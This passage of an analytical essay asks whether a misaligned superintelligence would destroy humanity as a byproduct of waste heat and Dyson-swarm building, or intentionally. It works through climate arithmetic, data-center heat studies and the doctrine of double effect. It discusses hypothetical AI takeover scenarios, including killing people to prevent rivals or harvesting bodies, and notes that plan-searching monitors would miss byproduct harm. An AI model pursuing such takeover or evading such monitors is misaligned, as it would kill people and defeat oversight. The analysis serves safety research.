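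Soares, who has argued this point with Christiano, thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, if that care has to last as the AI becomes far more capable and reflects on its values. He compares people with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them. Horses are still around partly because some people enjoy having them, and he sees no reliable way to give an AI a similar fondness for people.

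Soares's objection is convincing if developers have to instill the concern deliberately. Christiano hopes that some concern might arise without anyone aiming at it precisely, as it did in humans, many of whom care a little about creatures of no use to them. Nobody knows whether training would have the same effect. But because an AI would give up only a small share of the available energy by sparing the Earth, it would need only a little concern for humans, which is a much weaker requirement than full alignment. Soares's "almost as hard" seems too strong without an argument that small concerns are as rare as large ones.

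A slight concern could also fail to protect the Earth for reasons other than the loss of sunlight, such as the danger that people would build a rival superintelligence. If leaving people free carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing half of the Sun's output to that rival, the expected loss would be more than a thousand times the minimum energy given up by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. A system might be able to prevent this by monitoring people, but Soares thinks getting rid of them would be easier.

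Whether the Earth is spared also depends on what exactly the system cares about. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. Growing their food from sunlight would take much more, but still a small fraction of what the Earth receives. A system that cared slightly about human survival, but not about forests, cities or freedom, might therefore keep people somewhere that needs fewer resources, rather than spare the Earth. Other participants in the debate worry that if training can accidentally produce a trace of kindness, it can also produce a trace of cruelty.

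### The years before the swarm

These losses are all measured as shares of the Sun's output, which a system could not use until it had built the swarm. Before then, the Earth's mines, factories, farmland and power stations would be nearly everything within its reach, so leaving them to people would mean giving up a far larger share of its resources.

It is not clear how much of the Earth an advanced AI would need. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that intelligent machines will turn most of the Sun into computers and other equipment within 10,000 years. The essay suggests that consuming the Earth would probably supply more than enough energy to work out how to do this. Much less might be enough. The first square kilometer of panels on Mercury would deliver about 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and existing data centers already use eighteen times that. An AI that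 could design the necessary machines with the computers it already had, and launch them on existing rockets, could leave most of the planet alone.

The system's main reason to take more would be to save time. Over the roughly five billion years the Sun has left to shine, leaving the minimum gap for the Earth would lose as much energy as starting the swarm 2.3 years late. If sparing the Earth's industry and farmland delayed the swarm by ten years, the delay would lose more than four times as much energy as the gap. A very patient system with a slight concern for people might still accept this. But a system that discounted the future by 1 percent a year would lose almost 10 percent of everything it hoped to gain by waiting those ten years, and a concern of one part in a billion could not outweigh that loss.

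Soares adds that living things are also fuel. Quoting a figure from memory, he says that burning everything alive on a square meter of ground yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. That gain is negligible for a system that can wait for more sunlight, but Soares thinks it could be worth having for one that is trying to send probes to distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

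Competition would also make a system less willing to wait. *On Eating the Sun* argues that if several agents were fighting for control, each would have a strong incentive to build machines quickly, whereas a single coordinated power might be more reluctant to do anything it could not easily reverse. A system in a race could therefore have good reason to build as much as possible on the Earth first, near existing mines and factories. Nearly all the power it used there would turn into heat.

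## How waste heat could make the Earth uninhabitable

The energy that machines use eventually turns into heat, called *waste heat*. A data center's chips turn electricity straight into heat, and its fans use some electricity to move air, which friction then slows and warms. Waste heat also includes the heat a power station gives off while generating electricity. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) quotes the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, who pointed out in 1969 that the energy people use turns into heat. Budyko had calculated that, if human energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, its heat would in less than two hundred years be comparable to the energy coming from the Sun.

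Better computers would release less heat for each calculation, but physics sets a minimum. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), real logic gates typically release about 100,000 times as much. Hardware that reached Landauer's limit could therefore do 100,000 times as much computing for the same heat, which is about 17 doublings. A computer designed to erase fewer bits could do even more.

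More efficient computing would help if the system had a bounded goal, because it could finish its task with much less energy. A system with an open-ended goal would have reason to use the saved energy for more computing, and the planet would warm just as much if total energy use stayed the same.

### How a planet sheds heat

A data center can pass its heat to the surrounding air or to a river, but the Earth is surrounded by empty space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) explains that the planet can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. According to the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square meter of a perfectly black surface radiates σT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A 1 percent rise in temperature therefore increases the radiation by about 4 percent. A planet that receives extra heat warms until it radiates as much as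 it receives, but the new temperature may be too high for people to survive.

Balbi and Lingam write this balance as an equation for the average square meter of the Earth's surface:

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square meter (W/m²). The equation divides S by 4 because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. A is the fraction of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3, so the Earth absorbs 238 W/m². Q is the waste heat. T is the surface temperature, now about 288 K, or 15 °C. The factor τ (tau) represents the greenhouse effect. The surface radiates 390 W/m², but the atmosphere sends part of this back, and only 238 W/m² reaches space, so τ is about 0.61.

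Solving the equation for the warming gives

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Human energy use now averages about 0.04 W/m² over the Earth's surface, which warms it by roughly 0.01 K. Balbi and Lingam estimate that the greenhouse gases people have added contribute 2.7 W/m², nearly 70 times as much.

### How much heat would be too much

If Q rises to 20.5 W/m², the term in parentheses is 1.086. Its fourth root is 1.0208, and the surface warms by 6 K. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table, and the last two columns apply the formula t = k/r for constant growth:

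| Warming | Likely result | Waste heat in W/m² | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Ecosystems collapse | 20 | 520 | 313 | 42 |
| 12 K | Heat makes much of the Earth uninhabitable for people | 42 | 1,080 | 349 | 47 |
| 42 K | The oceans begin to escape into space | 172 | 4,400 | 419 | 56 |
| 85 K | Water boils at the surface | 432 | 11,000 | 465 | 62 |

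Balbi and Lingam take the 6 K threshold from simulations in which the loss of some species leads to the loss of others that depend on them. The 12 K threshold comes from research on heat stress in mammals, which must shed body heat to survive. At about 330 K, 42 K above the present average, water vapor would rise high enough into the atmosphere for sunlight to break it apart, and the planet would gradually lose its hydrogen.

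About nine doublings of present energy use would be enough to cause ecological collapse, and three more would be enough to cause the loss of the oceans. Balbi and Lingam allow that the oceans might start to escape at a temperature 10 K higher or lower. Reaching the higher temperature would take nearly twice as much waste heat as reaching the lower one, but at 15 percent annual growth this shifts the date by only about four years.

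The dates are weak forecasts. Those in the last column come 39 years later if the 15 percent annual growth applies only to data centers' energy use. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) argues that the historical record falsifies steady exponential growth even at 1 percent a year. The thresholds don't depend on how fast energy use grows. Reaching 20 W/m² has much the same effect on the climate whether a system builds power stations quickly or slowly.

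The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it holds the greenhouse effect and the Earth's reflectivity fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with a climate simulation of heavily industrialized regions releasing 1.2 W/m². The formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulation 0.44 to 0.54 K. The gap may be much larger over the whole planet. Climate scientists' best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds nearly 4 W/m², eventually warms the surface by about 3 K. That is about 0.8 K for each W/m², while the formula gives 0.3 K. If waste heat caused similar warming for each W/m², 6 K of warming would take only about 8 W/m², or 200 times present energy use.

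Fuel would not necessarily run out before the planet overheated. Machines giving off 20 W/m² of waste heat would be using about 10,000 terawatts. Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the deuterium in seawater implies that fusion reactors could supply that for 48 million years, but no one has yet built a commercial fusion plant. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures also imply that the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium would last only about two years at that rate, and burning the fossil fuels would add a great deal of carbon dioxide. A system without fusion would need another very large energy source to overheat the planet with waste heat alone.

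### How quickly the planet would warm

The table gives the Earth's eventual temperature, but the oceans take a long time to heat up. Zhu and Zhu use a figure of 4.76 × 10²³ joules for each degree of warming, which means a steady 20 W/m² would take about nine years to produce nearly two-thirds of the eventual 6 K. Their figure comes from decades of slow warming, during which heat had time to sink into deep water, so sudden heating would probably warm the surface sooner.

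Energy use would therefore have to double well over nine times for machines to make the Earth uninhabitable within months, as MIRI suggests they could. If machines used as much power as the Earth receives from sunlight, 13 doublings above present energy use, the planet would warm by 6 K in about six months at most. Boiling the oceans, as the AI Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, would take far more power. Just heating all the seawater to 100 °C in a year would take about 100 times as much. Sable's generators copy themselves every hour, so in theory their output could grow 100-fold in less than seven hours. Real generators would have to obtain materials and shed their own heat at that pace, and nothing suggests that they could.

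### Two deadlines that need correcting

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate a "Kelvin limit", the point at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 373 K, where water boils. They find that energy use growing at 15 percent a year would reach it in 67 years. They start from 255 K (−18 °C), the temperature at which a black surface radiates the 238 W/m² that the Earth absorbs. This is the Earth's temperature as seen from space, but the greenhouse effect makes the ground 33 K warmer. They therefore require 118 K of warming when 85 K would be enough. Starting from 288 K shortens the time to 62 years.

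This correction is small because the calculation assumes exponential growth in energy use. The choice of endpoint affects the timeline more. At the same growth rate, warming reaches 6 K after 42 years, so ecosystems would collapse two decades before the water boiled.

Zhu and Zhu's *Part II* gives a much shorter deadline of 6.5 years. They multiply the 0.3 °C that they say remains before global warming reaches 1.5 °C by the heat needed for each degree, which gives a "buffer" of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 W/m² more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, the buffer would be used up in 6.5 years.

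The arithmetic is right, but the result has almost nothing to do with AI. The 1.36 W/m² is mainly the effect of greenhouse gases, as Zhu and Zhu acknowledge, although they also describe it as waste heat. All human energy use would take about 225 years to release enough heat to fill the buffer, and data centers alone would take about 80,000 years. The Earth would radiate away most of that heat in the meantime, so waste heat at present levels would never warm the planet by 0.3 °C.

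They also suggest that unchecked AI growth could shorten the deadline to four or five years. AI would then have to release an average of 10 to 21 times as much heat over the whole period as all human energy use does now. It would have to start almost immediately, and data centers currently account for less than 0.3 percent of human energy use. The calculation also assumes that the global ecosystem collapses irreversibly at 1.5 °C of warming, which has not been established.

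### The heat around today's data centers

The world's data centers release about 55 gigawatts of heat. Spread over the Earth, this is 0.0001 W/m², and the formula gives a warming of 0.00003 K. The heat is much more concentrated near a large site, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about how far it reaches.

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ et al., 2026) used satellite measurements of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024 to study data centers outside dense cities, comparing the months after each one opened with the years before. The surface was about 2 °C warmer on average after opening, and up to 9 °C warmer. The paper reports some warming as far as 10 kilometers away and estimates that it could affect more than 340 million people.

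The blogger Andy Masley objected that satellites measure surface temperature, and new roofs and parking lots get hotter in the sun than the grass they replace. He also argued that the servers give off too little heat to explain the warming. A large data center using 100 megawatts could deliver at most 12.5 W/m² to the land within 1.6 kilometers, and only if none of its heat rose or blew away. Keeping that land 1.5 °C warmer, as Marinoni and colleagues reported, would take at least 15 W/m². Masley estimates that only 2 to 5 percent of the heat would reach the ground, enough to warm it by a few hundredths of a degree. But he could not explain why the temperature jumped when the data centers opened instead of rising during construction.

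*New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a later study, led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation, that compared 12 data centers near Tokyo with control sites over 13 years. By day, the ground was about 2 °C cooler after a data center opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. At night, when heat from the servers should be easiest to detect, the wider area warmed by less than 0.3 °C. Warming on the scale that Marinoni and colleagues reported would take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the sites could release. Waste heat therefore can't explain the warming they reported, and roofs don't explain it everywhere.

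People living very close to a data center may still notice the heat. For Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), researchers drove cars fitted with temperature sensors around four sites near Phoenix. The air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind, and at times as much as 2.2 °C warmer, with a detectable difference up to about half a kilometer away. This fits with Jing's study, which allows for slight warming of the air within a few hundred meters of cooling vents. CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* (2026) reports that residents of Slough, which has a large cluster of data centers, probably feel the heat too.

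Producing 20 W/m² of waste heat over the whole planet would take about 100 million data centers of 100 megawatts each, or one for every five square kilometers of the Earth's surface, including the oceans.

### Where the energy comes from

Nuclear power adds heat to the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. A typical fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each watt of electricity adds about three watts of heat in total. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would probably be similar.

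Solar panels on the ground use energy that was arriving anyway, and add heat only if they absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels that turned all the light into usable power would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. Real panels are less efficient, so more of them are needed to supply the same power. If panels reflect 10 percent of the light and turn 20 percent into electricity, and the ground they cover would have reflected 30 percent, each watt of electricity adds about one watt of heat. Panels add almost no heat on dark ground that reflects no more light than they do.

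The warming from solar power on the ground is also limited. If panels made the whole Earth perfectly black, it would warm by 27 K, according to the formula, which would be terrible for people but not enough to boil the oceans. By then the panels would have covered all the farmland, so people would starve before the heat became the main danger.

Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down removes that limit. The heat lost in generating the electricity stays in space, but every watt that machines use on the ground adds heat to the Earth, as does whatever the beam loses in the air and at the receiver. Beamed power therefore heats the Earth less per watt than fusion does, but a system could keep adding beamed power long after it ran out of ground for solar panels.

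Machines that collect and use their energy in space can still affect the Earth. A Dyson swarm inside the Earth's orbit would block sunlight and give off much of the captured energy as infrared light, which might keep the Earth from freezing but would be useless to crops. A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet but also send heat back toward it. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that, according to the solar researcher Ian Marius Peters, a complete swarm beyond the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K.

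A complete swarm gets so hot because of its geometry. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) points out that the Earth radiates heat from an area four times as large as the disc on which it catches sunlight. A shell around the Sun catches light on its whole inner surface but can lose heat to space only from an outer surface of the same size. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the shell would reach about 400 K and heat everything inside it from all directions.

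A partial swarm farther out would do much less damage. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that one at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 K. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 percent of a sphere of that radius. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40 percent of Mercury's mass.

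Machines on the Earth could use only about 260 times as much energy as people use now before causing the same 3 K of warming. The partial swarm would generate about three billion times more than that. Preserving a livable climate would therefore severely restrict a system that stayed on the Earth, but would restrict it much less if it could build in space.

### Would a system let the Earth overheat?

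Machines also need cooling, so an AI system would have its own reasons to keep the planet from getting too hot, but those reasons are weak at the temperatures that would kill people. The maximum efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_H is the temperature of its heat source and T_C that of its surroundings. With a source at 800 K, an ideal engine turns 64 percent of the heat into work when its surroundings are at 288 K. That falls to 62.5 percent at 300 K, after 12 K of warming, and to about 59 percent at 330 K, when the oceans are beginning to escape into space. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's limit, rises in proportion to temperature, so it would be about 15 percent higher at 330 K than it is now. In one of Peters's calculations, the solar cells run at about 400 K.

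How much heat an AI system would tolerate would depend on whether it was short of energy or hardware. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper on how astronomers might detect alien computers, explains that running cold gives the most computing per unit of energy, while running hot gives the fastest computing per unit of mass. A system with limited energy and no need to hurry would therefore have reason to leave the warm Earth, but one with plenty of fusion fuel and too little hardware might accept a hot planet in order to grow quickly.

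It could also move its machines into space before the Earth became too hot, as *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) proposes for AI data centers. Zhu and Zhu are more doubtful, noting that a vacuum is a good insulator and that orbiting computers would need several square kilometers of radiators to shed gigawatts of heat. In *Part II* they conclude that moving computers to low orbit could not meaningfully reduce the heat load on the planet, partly because launching them also takes energy.

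The figure for the radiators is about right, but the need for them is not a strong reason for a system on this scale to stay on the ground. A flat radiator at 300 K sheds about 900 watts per square meter from its two sides combined, so shedding 10,000 terawatts would take about 11 million square kilometers of radiators, an area somewhat larger than Europe. The power stations and computers that produce the heat would also be enormous. The Earth can shed heat only by radiation and can't grow a larger surface, whereas a system in space can keep adding radiators. The cost of launching the first machines is a better reason for a system to stay on the ground for a while.

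A system that stayed on Earth and aimed to keep people alive could reduce the sunlight instead. Balbi and Lingam mention shades in space and reflective particles in the atmosphere. To offset 20 W/m² of waste heat, Earth would have to absorb about 9 percent less sunlight, which crops might survive. Offsetting 172 W/m² would require a 72 percent reduction, which would ruin most farming. Shading would let waste heat double a few more times, but only if the system gave human survival enough priority to block the sunlight.

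A system could start building a Dyson swarm from Mercury without overheating the Earth first. Heat is most dangerous if a system gets fusion or beamed power working on the ground well before it can move its factories off the planet, and then keeps doubling their number because waiting would set it back more than the heat does.

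## Whether the harm is a byproduct or intended

A system that kept building power stations while the planet overheated would kill people, possibly knowing in advance that it would, even though it did not need anyone to die. Whether it intended their deaths depends on what the deaths contribute to its plan.

An effect is an *end* of a plan if the system wants it for its own sake, and a *means* if it helps to bring about an end. If it is neither, it is a *byproduct*. To tell these apart, we can imagine removing the harm while keeping everything else the same, and ask how well the plan still serves the goal. If the power stations ran as before but their heat somehow hurt nobody, the system would finish its calculation just as soon, so the deaths are a byproduct. If the plan would work less well with the people alive, their deaths are a means. If the system would count their survival as a failure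 whatever else it achieved, their deaths are an end. The test doesn't show whether the system foresees a byproduct, because that depends on the system's predictions.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called catastrophes like the overheated planet *infrastructure profusion*. An AI turns much of the universe within its reach into infrastructure for some goal, and as a side effect prevents humanity from having the future it could have had. He contrasted this with *perverse instantiation*, in which a system satisfies its instructions in a way that nobody wanted. For example, a system told to make people smile might paralyze their faces into permanent grins, in which case the harm is the means by which it achieves its goal.

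The AI researcher Bill Hibbard has proposed the term "unintended instrumental actions" instead of instrumental goals, because a system that maximizes expected utility has only one goal. His term is a useful reminder that nobody asked for the power stations. But the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, follows the usual view that people intend their means as well as their ends. In that sense, the system intends to build the power stations, even though its designers do not intend it to.

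### Four cases

If a system killed people to stop them from building a rival, the deaths would be a means, because its plan would be less likely to succeed with those people alive. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people might detonate nuclear weapons near the system's machines. They think the system would urgently need to remove such threats, since it would not control when a rival appeared, and that it would do so before acquiring resources on a large scale. If they are right about the order, there may be few people left for waste heat to kill, and Soares's description of human extinction as a "side effect" would be wrong for most of the deaths.

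Deaths from heat or lost sunlight are a byproduct. A system that covers farmland with solar panels intends to take the light, but it would collect just as much if the farmers found food elsewhere.

Deaths are harder to classify when a system kills people for the matter in their bodies. The system has a use for the carbon and water but not for the deaths, yet it can't take the matter without killing people. That matter would be a weak reason to hunt people down, since everyone in the world together weighs roughly 400 million tonnes, about as much as two months of global iron ore output.

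Training can also lead a system, as a byproduct, to value an instrumental goal for its own sake. The agent that learned to collect keys came to value them this way, though training would have served its developers at least as well if it hadn't. If a system came to value power in the same way and killed people to get it, the deaths would be a means in the system's plan but a byproduct of its developers' plan.

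### The doctrine of double effect

The *doctrine of double effect*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of that name, holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The idea is usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defense if they intend only to save their own life.

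The philosopher Michael Bratman illustrates the distinction with two bombers, in a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrify the enemy population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door. He has worried a great deal about the children but concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect think Strategic Bomber's attack might be permissible and Terror Bomber's is not, even if both kill the same number of children.

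An AI that overheats the planet resembles Strategic Bomber in causing harm it does not intend, but the doctrine of double effect would not excuse it. One traditional version of the doctrine sets four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must not will the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must be great enough to compensate for the harm. The AI would fail the last condition, because the value of a completed calculation comes nowhere near compensating for human extinction. Plausible versions also require agents to look for less harmful alternatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a system that could have built in space would have had one.

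Foot describes a real case in which merchants sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. She compares them with imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers need people to die, but both groups are murderers, because earning a living does not justify either plan. An indifferent AI that knowingly causes deaths as a byproduct is in the same position as the merchants.

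Foot eventually decided that the doctrine of double effect was not the best explanation of such judgments. She thought they rested mainly on a different principle, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. A system that heats the planet injures people, so on her view it violates the stricter duty whether or not it intends the harm.

### Taking a body apart without intending a death

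Applying the working test to people killed for their matter requires imagining that they survive while a machine takes their bodies apart. If the test allows this, their deaths count as a byproduct, which seems absurd.

Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. Foot imagines a party of cave explorers trapped by rising water because a fat man is stuck in the exit. They blow him up with dynamite, then say they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot thinks that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would have trouble saying where to draw the line. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) describes how Jonathan Bennett made the problem worse. He pointed out that a terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over, so her plan would work just as well if they then came back to life.

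Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose and leads to their harm. A terror bomber does this, and so would an AI system that took people apart for their carbon. A system that overheated the planet would not, because it would have no use for the people.

Fischer and colleagues object to Quinn's account with a case in which Jack, who wants to ask Mary for a date, lies to Sam to get him out of the library. Sam leaves for a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in his plan and Sam came to harm, but what Jack did is hardly comparable to terror bombing. Quinn could require that the harm come from the same feature of the events that served the agent's purpose. That would clear Jack, but it would arguably clear the terror bomber too, since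 her purpose required only that people appear to be dead. This is a serious difficulty for a general theory, but it matters less for the AI case, because Jack couldn't have predicted the accident, whereas a capable system would predict exactly what taking a body apart does to the person.

The same difficulty can arise when killing is meant to stop interference. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone whose only defense against an attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would say that this person can intend only to stop the attacker, while foreseeing the attacker's death. Similarly, an AI might need people only to be powerless. Their deaths would be a byproduct if it destroyed their computers and power supply and they then starved, but a means if it released a poison that stopped them only by killing them.

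### How an intention shows itself

Bratman identified intentions by how they shape an agent's further planning. An intention gives the agent a problem to solve, rules out conflicting plans, and leads the agent to adjust its actions until it succeeds. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full. He will not order a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the children, and if the children move, he will change his target. Strategic Bomber has no reason to do any of this. Foot makes a similar observation about the driver of a runaway tram who steers toward one man to avoid five. If the man escapes by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver doesn't get out and hit him with a crowbar.

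Whether the harm is a byproduct or intended would matter to any survivors. Suppose some people lived through the heat in cooled shelters near the poles. A system that had killed everyone else to prevent them from building a rival would search the shelters, but it would have no reason to do so if the deaths were a byproduct. Even then, the survivors would still be in danger if the system's energy use kept doubling.

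### Two formal definitions

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner formalized the idea mathematically in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, they define an agent as intending an effect if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that effect. Their test considers a case where the effect happens whether or not the agent acts, whereas the working test considers one where the effect is removed.

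They compare the agent's action with a *reference set* of alternatives. The agent intends to bring about a set of effects if

value of the action ≤ value of the best alternative, with those effects guaranteed

and if this is not true for any smaller set of those effects. The second condition keeps out effects that merely come along with the ones that matter.

An example with invented numbers applies this definition to the waste-heat case. A system gets 100 points for finishing a calculation and gives no weight to people. It loses 10 points if it builds its machines on the Earth, where the heat kills everyone, and 12 points if it builds them in space, where the heat kills nobody. The system therefore builds on the Earth, for 90 points instead of 88. In a second version, people who survive have a 20 percent chance of stopping the work. Building in space then yields an expected 0.8 × 100 − 12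 = 68 points, while building on the Earth still yields 90 if the heat kills people before they can act.

The table gives the value of each alternative when certain effects are guaranteed. The system intends the smallest sets of effects that raise an alternative's value to 90.

| Guaranteed effects | Do nothing | Build in space, people harmless | Build in space, people a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
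| None | 0 | 88 | 68 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Costs are 10 | −10 | 90 | 70 |
| Everyone dies and costs are 10 | −10 | 90 | 90 |
| Calculation is finished | 100 | 88 | 88 |

In both versions the system intends to finish the calculation, since it would do nothing if the result were guaranteed. When people are harmless, it also intends to save two points by not going into space, but it does not intend the deaths, which add no points. When people are a threat, the system needs both the deaths and the saving to reach 90, so it intends both. The machines, the heat and the number of dead are the same in each version.

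The verdict also depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the deaths count as unintended even when people are a threat, because the AI would still prefer acting to doing nothing if the deaths were guaranteed to happen anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice. In their example, a man rescues one person instead of two because rescuing two would ruin his new shoes. He counts as intending to protect the shoes only if the set includes rescuing two. By the same reasoning, the set should include building in space.

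Under this definition, the problem of closeness becomes a question of which events to treat as separate. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends only the hit. If it has a single variable for both, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The same choice would determine whether a system that takes people's bodies apart intends their deaths, so the definition clarifies the dispute but doesn't resolve it.

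The definition also counts as intended some effects that an agent merely welcomes. A doctor may stop a futile treatment and be glad that this frees a bed, without having acted for the sake of the bed. The formula would still count both benefits as intended if continuing the treatment would be equally good only with both. Bratman's signs can help distinguish welcomed effects from intended ones. The doctor would not look for another way to empty the bed, but a system with 20 points at stake would have reason to kill people in some other way if the heat failed to do so.

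*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this approach and also doesn't count side effects as intended. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money does not intend to destroy someone else's car, even if he knows that he will. The paper's main correction is that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can affect. Suppose a program earns a reward whenever a user watches its videos, and the best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep, although it can't control whether that happens.

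Another proposed test of intention requires no knowledge of the agent's values. An experimenter guarantees an outcome, and if the agent then changes its behavior, the outcome counts as intended. By this test, the CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, because it kept running even when the coin was directly in front of it. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did change course. GPT-4, when told to get a user to say "banana", stopped trying once the user had said it.

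Language models are harder to test this way because the guarantee has to be put into words, and the wording can affect the model's answer in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for, or that naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling an AI that everyone will die whatever it does could distort its answer in the same way.

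### What the classification changes

Harm as a byproduct could kill people just as a hostile plan could, but developers would have to look for the danger in different places. In the byproduct case, a monitor that searches a system's plans for attempts to hurt people would find only orders for turbines and computer chips. Even in the scenario where people are a threat to the system, the choice of building site might be the only evidence of intent. To detect either plan, someone would have to estimate how much heat it would release and what effects that heat would have.

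A rule against intending harm would not forbid releasing the waste heat either. It could even give a system a reason to look for plans in which the deaths that benefit it are side effects. If the rule compared each plan only with doing nothing, a system threatened by people could build on the Earth and still comply, even though the resulting deaths would remove the threat. A rule that covered all foreseen harm would close this gap, but it would need to allow trivial harms, since almost any large project causes a few.

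On the other hand, a system can often avoid causing harm as a byproduct with little loss to its own goals, if it has any reason to. In the example, building in space scores only two points lower when people are harmless, so a system that counted everyone's death as a loss of three points would build there. When people are a threat, it would have to count their deaths as a loss of more than 22 points. The slight concern for people that Christiano hopes for would therefore protect them much better from byproducts than from plans that require their deaths. These figures assume that building in space is nearly as easy as building on Earth. A system with no factories off the planet could lose far more by changing its plan.

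### Foreseeing extinction and going ahead

"Indifferent" accurately describes a system that foresees human extinction, gives it no weight and proceeds. Whether a system is indifferent could be tested, at least in principle. If building in space took exactly the same resources as building on Earth, an indifferent system would have no reason to prefer either. A system with even slight concern for people would choose space, and one that wanted them dead would choose Earth. But calling a system "merely" indifferent suggests that it has done something less serious than intentional killing, a view that ordinary opinion and the law often reject.

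The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a profitable program after learning that it will harm the environment, and who says he doesn't care about the harm at all. Of those asked, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the program would help the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally. People therefore seem more willing to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it. Their answers are a poor guide to whether the chairman, or an AI, planned the harm, but they suggest that few people would accept indifference as an excuse.

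Lawyers use Jeremy Bentham's term *oblique intention* for side effects that a person knows will follow. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a standard example, in which a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance but has no wish to kill the passengers. In England and Wales, a jury can still find that he intended their deaths if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that he realized this.

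An unreliable bomb complicates matters. If it has a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, but they are certain to die if the plan works. Ashton therefore counts a side effect as obliquely intended if either of two probabilities is above a threshold C:

P(harm, given the action) > C, or P(harm, given the action and its success) > C

Suppose an AI estimates that its building project has a 10 percent chance of success, and that success would have a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. If failure would kill nobody, the overall chance of extinction is 9.5 percent. But if the threshold for oblique intent is a 90 percent chance of extinction given success, the AI obliquely intends human extinction.

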